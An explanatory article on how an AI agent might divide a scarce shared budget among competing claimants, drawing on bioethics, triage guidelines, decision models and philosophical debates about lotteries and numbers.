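# How AI agents should ration a shared scarce budget among competing claimants

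## What does it mean for an AI agent to ration a shared budget?

To ration is to divide a supply among people or uses that together need more than there is. Hospitals ration donor kidneys, and city governments ration repair money. Political theorists call such practices local justice, which *Justice and the allocation of scarce resources* (2009) defines as "the allocation by institutions of scarce goods and necessary burdens". An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses actions and carries them out with little human direction at each step. When an institution puts an agent in charge of a fund, it also hands over part of the rationing, because whatever the agent spends on one person or thing it cannot spend on another.

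*Solving Truly Massive Budgeted Monotonic POMDPs with Oracle-Guided Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Vora, Grussing and Ornik, 2024) plans the inspection and repair of 1,000 components of an administrative building, from roofing elements to boilers, using one fixed fund. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes homelessness services, in which communities across North America use points from a questionnaire to rank households for scarce housing.

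### Budgets, claimants and claims

The budget is the total that the agent may spend or hand out, measured in units such as dollars, beds or hours of staff time. A claimant is a person, group or asset that needs part of it. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) study services in which each person can receive at most one unit, so scarcity means a budget smaller than the number of people in need. When claimants need different amounts, the budget is scarce if it is smaller than the sum of their claims. A fund of 80 is scarce if claims total 200, but not if they total 70.

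A claim is what a claimant needs or is owed. The philosopher John Broome uses the word only for a duty that the distributor owes to the claimant herself. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) builds on Broome's theory and distinguishes a claim's amount from its strength. The amount is what it would take to satisfy the claim in full. The strength is how weighty the reason for satisfying it is, compared with the reasons for satisfying the other claims. In one of the paper's examples, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The amounts differ, but the claims are equally strong because Romeo promised to repay both. In another, two partners end a joint project worth 20, on which one worked one day a week and the other three. Each has a claim to the same 20, but the second partner's claim is three times as strong. An agent that receives only a list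 of amounts cannot tell whether the claims differ in strength.

The same examples differ in what a shortfall means. If Abram receives 10, Romeo still owes him another 10, even if Romeo can't pay it. Wintein and Heilmann call such a claim absolute. The partner who worked one day a week has only a notional claim, which entitles her to a share that depends on how her claim compares with the other one. If she receives 5, nothing has gone wrong. The difference plausibly matters a lot for an agent that will face the same claimants again next year, because an unpaid absolute claim looks like a debt to carry forward, unlike the 15 the partner didn't receive.

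When a claimant is an asset such as a boiler, any obligation is to the people who would be cold without it, not to the boiler itself, so a planner has to know how many people that is. *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* (2025) therefore gives each asset a usage level or importance, along with its costs and its own process of decay.

### Need and benefit

Need is how badly off a claimant is without help, and benefit is how much the help would improve their situation. Everyday speech uses "need" for both, and the philosophical literature is not much more consistent. Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, lists five interpretations current in health care: an immediate threat to life, a shortfall from good health now, a shortfall over a whole lifetime, and the capacity to benefit from treatment, either now or over a lifetime. *Severity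 as a moral qualifier of malady* analyses need as a relation between a person, a treatment and a goal. The relation holds only if the treatment would move the person towards the goal, so even a very ill person does not need a treatment that would not do this.

Allocation principles (rules that settle which claims count, how much, and who receives what) give different weights to a claimant's shortfall and capacity to benefit, so they are easier to compare if the two quantities are kept separate. Herlitz argues that a sensible concept of health need must combine them, which may be right for medicine. In Herlitz's example, Anna has a spinal injury that will leave her paralysed from the waist down without treatment, which would cure her fully. Ben has severe schizophrenia, and treatment would help him only slightly. On illustrative scales, Anna has a shortfall of 20 and a capacity to benefit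 of 20, while Ben has 50 and 5. An agent with one treatment to give will choose Ben if it goes by shortfall and Anna if it goes by benefit.

Poverty relief has the same structure. *Who Is Prioritized?* (2026), a study of China's Dibao programme of aid to poor households, notes that a household in extreme poverty may have to spend a transfer on basic consumption, while a somewhat better-off household may be able to invest the same sum and keep its income growing.

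Benefit is also much harder to estimate than need. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) treat need as a person's expected outcome without the intervention, which a model can often learn from existing records. Benefit is the difference between a person's outcomes with and without the intervention, and nobody observes both. Across five randomised trials, in fields from job training to headache treatment, Sharma and Wilder found that people at higher risk gained more on average in most cases, but the gains varied widely in ways the risk score did not explain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a worse case in unemployment services, where the predicted length of a person's unemployment was in general unrelated to how much the service helped. An agent that ranks people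 by need because it can measure need may therefore do little for total benefit, though there can be good moral reasons for putting need first anyway.

### A budget of 80

Suppose an agent has a budget of 80, and a clinic, a school and a supply depot each apply for money from it. Each claim has two parts, and the first does more good per unit of money than the second.

| Claimant | Claim | First part | Benefit of first part | Second part | Benefit of second part |
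|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 40 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 8 |
| School | 60 | 30 | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Depot | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 33 |

The claims exceed the budget by 120. Within each part, the benefit grows in proportion to the money spent, so spending 10 on the school's first part yields 8. Falling returns like these are common in practice. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (Vora, Grussing and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for one simple repair problem, each extra unit of budget adds no more value than the unit before it.

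The table puts health care, schooling and supplies on a single scale of benefit, which is valid only if someone has already found a defensible way to compare them. It also has no figures for need. The depot has the most to gain, but without funding, the patients or the pupils may be far worse off than the depot's users.

The table also treats money as divisible, but what money buys often is not. In *Dividing the Indivisible*, Young (1994) counts a thing as indivisible if it loses much of its value when divided, such as a house or a painting. Young lists eight ways to allocate such things, including drawing lots, taking turns, selling the thing and sharing the proceeds, and giving it to whoever is first in line.

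If the agent can divide money freely and wants the largest total benefit, it gives 20 to the clinic, 50 to the depot and the last 10 to the school, for a total benefit of 82. Now suppose that each part must be funded in full or not at all, because a third of a roof doesn't keep out rain. Funding the first parts of the clinic and the depot costs 70 and yields 74, and no remaining part is small enough to fund with the 10 left over. Funding the first parts of the school and the depot costs 80 and also yields 74. No other combination yields more, so the agent can no longer decide between the clinic and the school by maximizing total benefit, which was enough to determine the whole allocation when the money was divisible.

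So far the agent has made a single decision, but most real budgets are renewed, and a series of decisions can be unfair even if each one looks fair on its own. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) studied a rule that raises the lowest share as high as possible in every round, after adjusting for what each participant contributed to the pool. They showed that people with the same average demand can still receive very different totals. Suppose two teams own equal halves of a computer that offers 10 hours a day. The first team wants 10 hours on both Monday and Tuesday, while the second wants none on Monday and 20 on Tuesday. The first team gets all 10 hours on Monday, and each team gets 5 on Tuesday. Both teams asked for 20 hours over the two days, but the first received 15 and the second received 5.

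### What an agent adds to a formula

A formula for dividing money takes the claims as given, returns the shares, and has no role after the money is paid out. An agent may have to find out the claims for itself. *InfraLib* (Thangeda, Ornik and colleagues, 2024), a software framework for simulating infrastructure management, models components whose true condition usually stays hidden until someone inspects them. Inspections cost money and can give a wrong reading. In the 2023 model of Vora and colleagues, inspections and repairs draw on the same budget, so the agent spends part of the money on learning where the rest is needed.

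An agent also acts repeatedly and can change course when a payment turns out badly. If it is a language model, it may fill gaps in its instructions. Pokharel and colleagues gave language models data on pairs of homeless households and told them to choose one of each pair for transitional housing, the scarcer and more intensive of two services. The prompt mentioned household need and available resources but did not specify whether the place should go to the household at greater risk or to the one more likely to stay housed afterwards. A language model will usually fill such a gap with a priority that nobody chose, whereas a formula with a missing term produces no answer until someone supplies the term.

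The standard model for repeated choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Going faster to see further*, a study of stock control for perishable goods, describes how an agent observes the state of its environment, selects an action, receives a reward, then observes the new state and chooses again. For the three claimants, the state could be the condition of each building and the money left. An action is a set of payments for the month. The model also needs the chances of moving from one state to another, such as the chance that an unrepaired clinic roof starts to leak. The reward is a number that scores how well things are going.

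"Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. So if fairness depends on who lost out last year, the designer has to include last year's shares in the state, or the agent will plan without taking them into account. Vora and colleagues similarly add the amount of money already spent to the state so that the agent cannot overspend.

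A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might meet. A schedule set in January fixes what the clinic will get in June, while a policy makes that amount depend on whether the roof has leaked by then. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward over time, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Because it takes later rewards into account, an MDP improves on simple if-then rules. *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift*, a paper on rehabilitation exercises, notes that fixed thresholds do not weigh the later consequences of a decision. For example, an agent that always repairs whatever is in the worst condition will pass over a cheap repair today that would have prevented an expensive one next year.

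When the agent cannot see the state directly, the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent bases its decisions on the probability of each possible state and updates those probabilities after each inspection.

Whom the agent favours depends on what its designer tells it to maximise. Vora and colleagues maximised the sum of the expected times before each component fails, and they noted that one could instead maximise the shortest of those times. With the same building and budget, an agent given the second objective spends money on the component expected to fail soonest, even where repairing another would add more years to the total.

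### Who should get what?

Most people could quickly say how to divide the 80 using the table above, but their answer would combine several decisions. Young separates three: the way of dividing, the distributive principle, and the criterion the principle applies to. An agent that acts over time on someone else's behalf has to make a few more.

- Whose claims count? The school could enter as one claimant or as several hundred pupils. Even a rule of equal treatment has to specify whether it equalises persons, families or communities.
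- What does the agent measure? It could be need, benefit, the sum owed or time spent waiting. In an example from *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025), six people apply for a subsidy, two of whom need 10, two 20 and two 30, and the first fairness measure that the work applies to them takes no account of those differences.
- Which rule turns the measurements into shares? Young's candidates are parity, proportionality and priority: equal treatment, shares in ratio to some measured difference, or first in line. They can give three different answers from the same data.
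- What happens over time? An unpaid claim may lapse or carry over, and this year's loser may or may not go first next year.
- Who decides all this? According to Pokharel and colleagues, priority rules in social services grow out of social and political processes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) raises the question of whether AI agents should take a more active part in fair allocation, and suggests that markets are often more practical than a single coordinator, which would make the agent one bidder among many.
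- Who checks? Suppose the agent pays the depot 50. The depot has the largest claim and also the most to gain, so the payment fits a rule based on either, and the accounts alone will not show which one the agent followed.

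## Who should come first when not everyone can be helped?

Bioethicists have studied this question in unusual detail because two patients cannot share a heart, and the one who goes without usually dies. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) sorts the proposed answers into four pairs. Lotteries and first come, first served aim to treat people equally. Sickest first and youngest first favour the worst off. Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years maximise total benefit. Instrumental value gives priority to people who will be useful, and reciprocity to people who have been useful in the past.

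Persad and colleagues argue that "medical need" can't settle who comes first without ethical judgment. A doctor may be able to predict how long a patient would live with a new liver, but whether those years should decide who gets it is a moral question. Persad and colleagues also judge each of the eight principles to be either insufficient or flawed. An insufficient principle leaves out something relevant, but it can still be part of a larger system. A flawed principle relies on something irrelevant, and adding other principles doesn't fix that. The flaw is inherent if it belongs to the principle itself, and practical if it appears only when people apply the principle.

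### Lotteries and queues

A lottery gives each candidate the same chance at something indivisible. It is quick, needs little information, is hard to corrupt, and prevents a small difference between two people from deciding which of them lives. But it also ignores large differences, such as when one patient would gain 40 years and another four months. Persad and colleagues call it insufficient and would use it between roughly equal candidates. Some philosophers would also draw lots when one option saves more people than the other.

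The American Thoracic Society has defended first come, first served for intensive care beds as "a natural lottery". Persad and colleagues reply that arrival is far from random. Well-off people hear about a treatment earlier, travel faster and can wait without worrying about work or childcare. Because the queue rewards wealth and connections, Persad and colleagues reject it as practically flawed. Its defenders also argue that a queue spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to a later arrival. This is a serious argument, but it only supports letting patients keep what they have, and a hospital could do that while choosing among new arrivals another way. An agent that handles web applications in the order they arrive has the same problem as the queue, since the first school to apply is likely to be the one with a full-time grant writer.

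### The sickest and the youngest

Emergency rooms treat the sickest first, and transplant systems have given hearts and livers to the sickest patients. Putting the sickest first fits the widespread feeling that we must rescue a person in immediate danger. Defenders add that the sickest are probably the worst off overall, since healthier patients may recover without help or benefit from later treatment.

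Persad and colleagues object that treating the sickest first ignores how much the treatment will help. That alone would make the principle insufficient, but they call it inherently flawed because, in a lasting shortage, how sick someone is today is arbitrary. Suppose one liver is available for two patients, one acutely ill and the other healthier now but with a progressive disease. Giving it to the first makes sense if the second can have another in time. If livers are always scarce, giving the second patient one later deprives a third. Priority for the sickest also rewards exaggeration, and some transplant centres have misrepresented their patients' condition to obtain organs.

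In *Complete Lives in the Balance*, Kerstein and Bognar (2010) defend giving priority to the sickest. They argue that severe pain is urgent even for someone who has good health at other times of life, and that the needs of future patients compete with present need without discrediting it. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) reply in *Standing By Our Principles* that scarce organs extend life rather than relieve pain, and that people sensibly accept a root canal now to have less pain later. They say that under absolute scarcity, the people with the greatest medical need are those who have not yet had a complete life and could benefit substantially.

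Kerstein and Bognar seem right that present sickness is a poor guide to who will end up worst off, as the liver example shows, but it can still matter. How much it should count depends largely on whether the shortage will end. An agent whose fund refills every month can reasonably help the most urgent claimant first if it has good reason to expect money for the others before they get much worse. Without that reason, the agent is choosing who will get no help at all.

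Youngest-first allocation gives priority to the young on the grounds that people who die young have had the fewest years, and so are worst off over a whole life. Its defenders add that age differs from race or sex because everyone passes through each age, so a rule that favours the young can favour each person in turn. But a strict version ignores prognosis. It also puts a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, which Persad and colleagues think is wrong. They judge the principle insufficient and keep it in modified form.

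### Lives, life-years and quality of life

Saving the most lives is easy to justify when other things are equal, and it avoids ranking one person's life against another's, but other things are rarely equal. Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten. Counting life-years favours the 20-year-old by 60 to 30, but it ignores how the years are distributed. The same total can consist of many years for a few people or a few years for many, and it can go to people who have already lived long. Persad and colleagues consider neither principle sufficient by itself and include both.

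A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health, where 1 is full health. In a British measure that Persad and colleagues cite, moderately impaired mobility has a weight of 0.85, so ten years with it count as 8.5 QALYs. Allocating by QALYs means choosing the option that yields the most of them.

Disability advocates object that ranking patients by QALYs penalizes disabled people. Suppose two people need the same drug to live another ten years, and one of them will use a wheelchair throughout. On the British weights she would gain 8.5 QALYs and the other patient 10, so she would lose the drug because of a disability unrelated to it. Persad and colleagues add that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year of life as much as anyone does. Their larger complaint is that a QALY total ignores how benefits are distributed. It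 can rate treating appendicitis, which gives a few people many QALYs each, as equal to capping teeth, which gives many people a few each.

Ignoring quality of life altogether also causes problems. If a year with impaired mobility counts the same as a year with full mobility, restoring someone's mobility counts for nothing. John McMillan and Tony Hope describe a health service that must choose between two expensive drugs, neither of which affects mortality, so quality of life is the main thing to compare. Kerstein and Bognar argue that quality matters even for life-saving treatment, because without any measure of it, three years of unawareness would rank above one year of active life with one's family. Persad and colleagues would handle that case by counting only years of adequate conscious life. The disability objection is therefore stronger when QALYs are used to value extending a disabled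 person's life than when they are used to compare treatments that improve health.

US federal rules roughly follow that line. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) took effect in July 2024. Its section *Value assessment methods* (2024) forbids organisations that receive the department's funds from denying people equal access to a service by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. A proposed settlement of a lawsuit against the rule would leave this section unchanged, according to the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice's Proposed Resolution* (2026). AAFA (2023), a patient organisation for asthma and allergies, points out that an older provision in the Affordable Care Act goes further. It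 bars Medicare from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage, whether or not the treatment extends life.

### Usefulness, desert and responsibility

In the 1960s, committees in Seattle chose which patients would receive scarce dialysis. They considered prognosis and current health, but also dependants and social worth, and their policy favoured parents and churchgoers. Two critics wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure", referring to the American writer who never married and spent two years living in a cabin. Persad and colleagues conclude from this that allocators must not enforce conventional ways of life.

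Persad and colleagues leave room for a narrower kind of usefulness, which they call instrumental value. Under this principle, workers who make influenza vaccine get it first because protecting them saves other people, not because their own lives count for more. But people disagree about who is useful, and some bend the rules to qualify, as American students did to get deferments from military service. The usefulness must also be relevant to the shortage. Funeral directors may be essential in an influenza pandemic, but that gives them no special claim to an intensive care bed. Persad and colleagues call the principle insufficient and accept it only in some public health emergencies.

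Reciprocity, which many writers call desert, rewards past service or sacrifice. Candidates include former organ donors, volunteers in vaccine trials and nurses whose employers required them to treat contagious patients. Checking such claims can take a long time and humiliate people, and rewarding past acts does not save more lives in future. Persad and colleagues would limit reciprocity to irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses, which would include past organ donors but exclude laboratory staff who made vaccine at little personal risk.

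Personal responsibility can justify priority in two ways. A patient who agrees to improve her health can get priority for an instrumental reason, because she will then use fewer resources, while one who has always lived healthily can get it as a deserved reward. The second is much harder to apply fairly, since someone has to reconstruct years of behaviour and decide how much of it was up to the patient. If a healthy record partly reflects income, rewarding it fails the same practical test that ruled out the queue. An agent that reads case notes will often see such facts, so its designers need to decide in advance whether they count.

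### The complete lives system

Since no single principle suffices, Persad and colleagues combine five: youngest first, life-years, most lives, lotteries and, in public health emergencies, instrumental value. Their complete lives system is meant to let more people live through every stage of life. Priority rises from infancy, peaks between roughly 15 and 40, and then declines. Adolescents come before infants because an early death would waste the years of education and care they have received, and because they have formed plans that take a whole life to carry out.

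Kerstein and Bognar first object to that peak. If people with the fewest years are the worst off, infants should come first. The system's defence against the charge of age discrimination is that a 70-year-old it turns away benefited from its priority for the young when she was young. That defence fails for infants, who will never have that benefit if they are turned away. Kerstein and Bognar also ask why investment should stop counting at 20, when a 40-year-old surgeon has received far more training than a student and may have had little time to give anything back. Even a survey that Persad and colleagues cite seems to count against the peak, since 76% of respondents put a five-year-old first and 13% a 20-year-old.

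Persad and colleagues reply that investment means the care and education everyone is entitled to by a given age, which excludes professional training and explains why the curve levels off. This answers the objection about the surgeon but not the one about the infant.

The second objection is that the system has no method for balancing its principles when they conflict. Kerstein and Bognar propose one for lives and life-years. Their method compares two groups by the ratio of life-years gained and the ratio of lives saved, and favors the group with the advantage in the larger ratio. For example, saving one person for 11 years gains more life-years than saving five people for two years each, by a ratio of 11 to 10. But saving the five saves more lives, by a ratio of 5 to 1, so the method favors them. This is equivalent to multiplying the number of people in each group by the group's total life-years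 and choosing the larger product, here 50 against 11. The table applies this calculation to the three cases they used to challenge the system.

| Choice | Persad and colleagues' answer | Product of lives and life-years |
|---|---|---|
| One 18-year-old for 52 years, or two for 2 years each | The one | 52 against 8: the one |
| One person of 20 for 4 years, or two people of 55 for 2 years each | The 20-year-old, or perhaps a lottery | 4 against 8: the two |
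| One 20-year-old for 5 years, or one infant for 80 years | The infant | 5 against 80: the infant |

The two approaches disagree only in the second case, where Persad and colleagues decide by age, which the product formula ignores. The formula also gives odd results, such as saving 80 people for a week each rather than two people for 30 years each. Kerstein and Bognar offer it only as a starting point, to be adjusted in light of research on which trade-offs people accept.

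Persad and colleagues say they never meant to supply an algorithm. That is a fair answer for a hospital committee, whose members can argue about a hard case until they agree. An agent acting alone can't do this, so its designers have to decide how much weight each principle gets.

### Triage rules since 2020

Triage means sorting claimants by priority when not all can receive treatment in time or at all. The COVID-19 pandemic forced many hospitals and governments to write down how they would do it. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found public guidelines in 26 states. Of these, 24 used a scoring system, usually the SOFA score, which rates failure across six organ systems from 0 to 24 and is used to predict short-term survival. Eleven excluded patients with certain conditions, such as metastatic cancer or severe dementia.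 Six broke ties by age, and five suggested first come, first served as a tie-breaker, despite the objections to it.

*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) translated five North American rules into a form a computer can run. In the versions below, fewer points mean higher priority.

| Rule | Survival score | Other factors | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Three priority levels | Excluded conditions | Lottery |
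| Maryland | 1 to 4 points | Severe illness +4, pregnancy −1 | Age group, then lottery |
| Pittsburgh | 1 to 4 points | Severe illness +4, essential worker −1, disadvantaged neighbourhood −1 | Age group, then lottery |
| University of California | 1 to 4 points | Severe illness +4, major illness +2, pregnancy −2, bonus for critical care workers | Lottery |
| Saskatchewan | Two bands | Excluded conditions | Pregnancy, health care work, age group, then lottery |

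All five start from survival and end with a lottery. Most of the moral disagreement is in the columns between, and it changes who gets a ventilator. Piscitello and colleagues describe a patient with a SOFA score of 6 and a condition likely to kill within a year, who would have high priority in New York but intermediate priority in Pennsylvania. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same group of critically ill patients. One put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest category and the other put 8.9% there, and these were substantially different patients.

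Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years may seldom conflict in a real hospital, though philosophers' examples set them against each other. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, simulated six allocation rules on records of 3,707 admissions in New York State, with one bed for every two patients. Ranking by ten-year age bands saved about 29 more lives per thousand patients than a lottery, compared with 13 for the New York rule and 8.5 for Maryland's. It also saved by far the most life-years, about 3,400 per thousand patients against roughly 420 for each of the other two. But among white patients, who were older on average, it saved only about four extra lives per thousand, and rules that saved more lives also produced larger differences between racial groups. The simulation left out reassessment of patients already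 on ventilators and assumed that everyone without a bed died, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern.

The law has limited what these rules may contain. According to *No protocol and no liability*, the federal Office for Civil Rights reviewed Alabama's guidelines over alleged discrimination based on intellectual disability and age. Walsh and colleagues report that the office's later guidance, issued in 2022, led several states to revise their own guidelines.

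Germany went further with a law of December 2022, described in the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), which allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and not disability, age or frailty. The law also barred doctors from taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another, which preserved the part of first come, first served that its defenders value most. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in an order published in November 2025 because the power to make such rules belongs to the German states. It did not decide whether the criteria were acceptable. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners asked the states to agree on uniform protection without delay.

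### Should a crisis change the criterion?

Hospitals often put the sickest patients first on an ordinary night and the patients most likely to survive first in a disaster. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, staff at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, working without electrical power, began their evacuation with patients who could walk and ended with the critically ill. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) look for one consistent criterion that yields both practices. They express each person's welfare as a number that can be compared across people, such as a chance of survival. A utilitarian criterion ranks allocations by the average of these numbers, while a Rawlsian criterion, named after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks them by the lowest number.

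Echenique and colleagues show that the simplest rule, which switches to the utilitarian criterion whenever welfare falls below a threshold, can fail. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 10% and 50%, one ventilator would double either chance, and welfare below 40% counts as a crisis. A planner who assumes a crisis maximises the average by treating the stronger patient, but the average is then 55%, so there is no crisis. A planner who assumes normal times maximises the lowest chance by treating the weaker patient, but that chance is then only 20%, so there is a crisis. An agent following this rule could switch back and forth indefinitely.

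Their solution is to let the weight on the worst off vary with welfare and to require that the two agree. In the ventilator model, welfare *v* must satisfy

*v* = (1 − ρ(*v*)) × average + ρ(*v*) × minimum,

where the weight ρ(*v*) rises from 0 to 1 as *v* does. In the simplest case, where ρ(*v*) = *v*, the solution is *v* = average ÷ (1 + average − minimum). Now take 100 patients and 50 ventilators. Frail patients have a 10% chance of survival, the others have 50%, and a ventilator doubles either.

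| Frail patients | Who comes first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance | Welfare *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The strong | 71 | 10% | 0.441 |
| 10 | The frail | 67 | 20% | 0.456 |
| 30 | The strong | 63 | 10% | 0.412 |
| 30 | The frail | 51 | 20% | 0.389 |

The criterion favours treating all the frail patients when there are 10 of them, even though this saves four fewer lives in expectation than treating the strong. Above about 19 frail patients, it favours treating the strong instead. With 30, treating the frail would save 12 fewer lives in expectation.

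The planner would make the same two choices if the weights on the average and the minimum were always equal instead of changing, because helping the frail would lose more lives in the second hospital. Once frail patients outnumber the ventilators, the planner always favours the strong, since some frail patient must go without and the minimum stays at 10% whatever the planner does. This result comes more from measuring the worst off by a single lowest number than from any special ethics of emergencies.

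Echenique and colleagues also characterise the converse criterion, which gives more priority to the worst off as total welfare falls. Their example from education is Indonesia, which directed scholarships to its poorest students and grants to schools in its poorest districts during the Asian financial crisis of 1997. They also suggest that two people with $50,000 each may be a better outcome than one with $95,000 and one with $25,000, because the person with $25,000 is close to poverty. If every income doubles, the unequal outcome may become the better one.

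The mathematics works in either direction and gives no reason to prefer one. How much the worst off would gain probably matters most. In the ventilator example, a frail patient gains 10 percentage points and a strong one gains 50, but a poor child about to leave school may gain more from a scholarship than a richer classmate would.

### When the claimants are buildings

School funding also shows how an institution can get priority because of the people it serves. Echenique and colleagues cite the US pandemic relief law of 2021, which prohibited states from cutting spending per pupil faster in high-poverty schools than elsewhere. The money went to schools, but the law measured it per pupil and set priority by the pupils' poverty. Each of the eight principles needs a similar adaptation before it can apply to the clinic, the school and the depot that share a budget of 80, and some cannot be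 adapted.

Counting benefits carries over most easily from patients to buildings, with people served in place of lives saved. Instrumental value is a marginal principle for patients but a central one for buildings, which have no other kind of value. If the depot supplies the clinic's medicines, part of what the depot receives helps the clinic's patients, and the benefit figures should include that help exactly once. Youngest first has no counterpart, because a boiler has no claim to a complete life. Its age matters only as a clue to how long it will last. Lotteries still work between roughly equal claimants.

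What claimants deserve should also carry little weight. If a school has neglected its roof for years, an agent that cut its share for that reason would punish pupils who had no say in the neglect.

"Sickest first" is the easiest rule to misapply. The best argument for it is that present suffering is urgent, and the people who suffer most may not be the ones who use the building in the worst repair. Suppose the clinic's patients would be worst off without help, followed by the school's pupils, but the depot is in the worst repair. An agent that meets claims in full, starting with the neediest users, gives 40 each to the clinic and the school, for a benefit of 61. One that starts with the building in the worst repair gives all 80 to the depot, for a benefit of 56. The largest possible benefit is 82, so putting the neediest users first gives up 21, which may well be justified. Going by disrepair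 gives up 26 and leaves both the patients and the pupils with nothing.

The complete lives system offers little help with rationing a shared budget. Persad and colleagues designed it for lasting shortages of things that save lives, such as hearts and vaccines, and they stress that money is different because people can divert it to other goals. They think it would be premature to apply the system even to health care as a whole.

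## Should the larger number win, or should chance decide?

Most people think that someone with one rescue boat should send it to five people rather than to one. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, disagreed. If he could save either five strangers or a sixth who was alone, he suggested that he would toss a coin, and he would do the same with 50 people on one side. A coin gives each of the six an even chance, which seemed to him to "best express my equal concern and respect for each person". Leaving all six to die would also treat them equally, so the principle Bradley finds in Taurek's essay adds that each person must get the greatest chance that everyone else can have too.

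Taurek argued, among other things, that hardly anyone would blame the sixth person for saving himself if the boat were his, and that what is permissible for him must be permissible for a bystander. Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that the permission belongs to the sixth person alone, because the life at stake is his own. Similarly, a man may perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but a bystander who loses nothing either way should save the life. An agent that spends other people's money is in the bystander's position, because it has nothing of its own at stake.

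Taurek also refused to add up different people's losses, because if five people die, nobody suffers five deaths. Parfit replied that 50 headaches in one person's life are more suffering than one headache, though the person never feels them all at once. Spread over 50 people, they are still about the same amount of suffering, even though no one feels the total. Taurek could grant this and insist that the total has no moral importance, but he would then have to accept that a harm to one person is exactly as bad as the same harm to each of a million. Parfit could think of nobody else who believed that except the writer C. S. Lewis.

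The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to show that the larger group should win without adding people's claims together. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, explains the argument with a small supply of medicine. Alan needs all of it, while Bob and Christine need half each. If only Alan and Bob were there, their claims would balance, and the rescuer could save either. Now Christine joins Bob. If the rescuer may still choose either side, Christine can object that Alan and Bob each affected the decision and she did not. So her claim must at least break the tie.

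Doggett is unconvinced by the tie-breaking argument. Even if the rescuer may save either side, Christine's arrival matters because he may now save her, and must do so if he saves Bob. A lottery that gave her side two chances in three would also take her presence into account. For that reason, Steuwer doesn't rest the case for saving the larger group on tie-breaking in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, though he also wants that group to win. Scanlon objects to the lottery that once the rescuer has fully weighed every claim and found more on one side, there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". That is persuasive if a claim is only a reason to save someone, but defenders of lotteries think it is also a reason to give that person a chance.

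A later reply to Taurek, *Save the Five*, starts from the weaker premise that a rescuer should raise a person's chance of survival whenever this affects nobody else. Suppose a die has already settled which of six people is alone on a small island and which five are on a large one, but nobody knows the result. Sending the boat to the large island gives each person a five-in-six chance of survival, while sending it to the small one gives each a one-in-six chance. The large island is therefore the better choice for each of the six considered separately, so the rescuer can justify saving the five without adding one person's loss to another's.

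Taurek himself came close to accepting this. He imagined people who buy a rescue boat together and agree in advance to use it for the larger number, since none of them knows where he will be and the policy gives each the best chance of rescue. An agent managing a shared fund is much more like the captain of that boat than like a passing stranger, because its rule is usually in force before anyone knows who will apply. The argument weakens when people can predict which group they will be in, since a remote village that will always be the smaller group gains nothing from a policy of helping the larger one.

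### Equal and weighted lotteries

John Broome's theory of fairness helps explain why a coin toss can seem fair even to people who would save the five. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out the theory, which Broome developed most fully in a 1990 paper. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment and nothing more. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, throwing it away would be perfectly fair, but it would be wrong because Broome's theory separately requires that claims be satisfied. A lottery is second best in fairness because only one patient gets the kidney, but both have the same chance of getting it, and Broome holds that this chance partly satisfies the loser's claim.

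Stronger claims should get a better chance of winning. Suppose the two business partners described earlier, one of whom worked three times as much as the other, had ended up with a painting instead of 20 in cash. A weighted lottery would give the partner who worked more a 75% chance of getting the painting and the other a 25% chance.

Broome (1998) holds in *Kamm on fairness* that when a rescuer can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but the rescuer should save the five anyway because that does so much more good. Others would hold a lottery weighted by group size. In Jens Timmermann's version, each of the six people has an equal chance of being picked, and the rescuer saves the person picked and anyone else in the same group.

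| Rule | Chance for the one, against five | Average survivors, one against five | Average survivors, one against 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 3 | 25.5 |
| Lottery weighted by numbers | 1/6 | 4.33 | 49.04 |
| Save the larger group | 0 | 5 | 50 |

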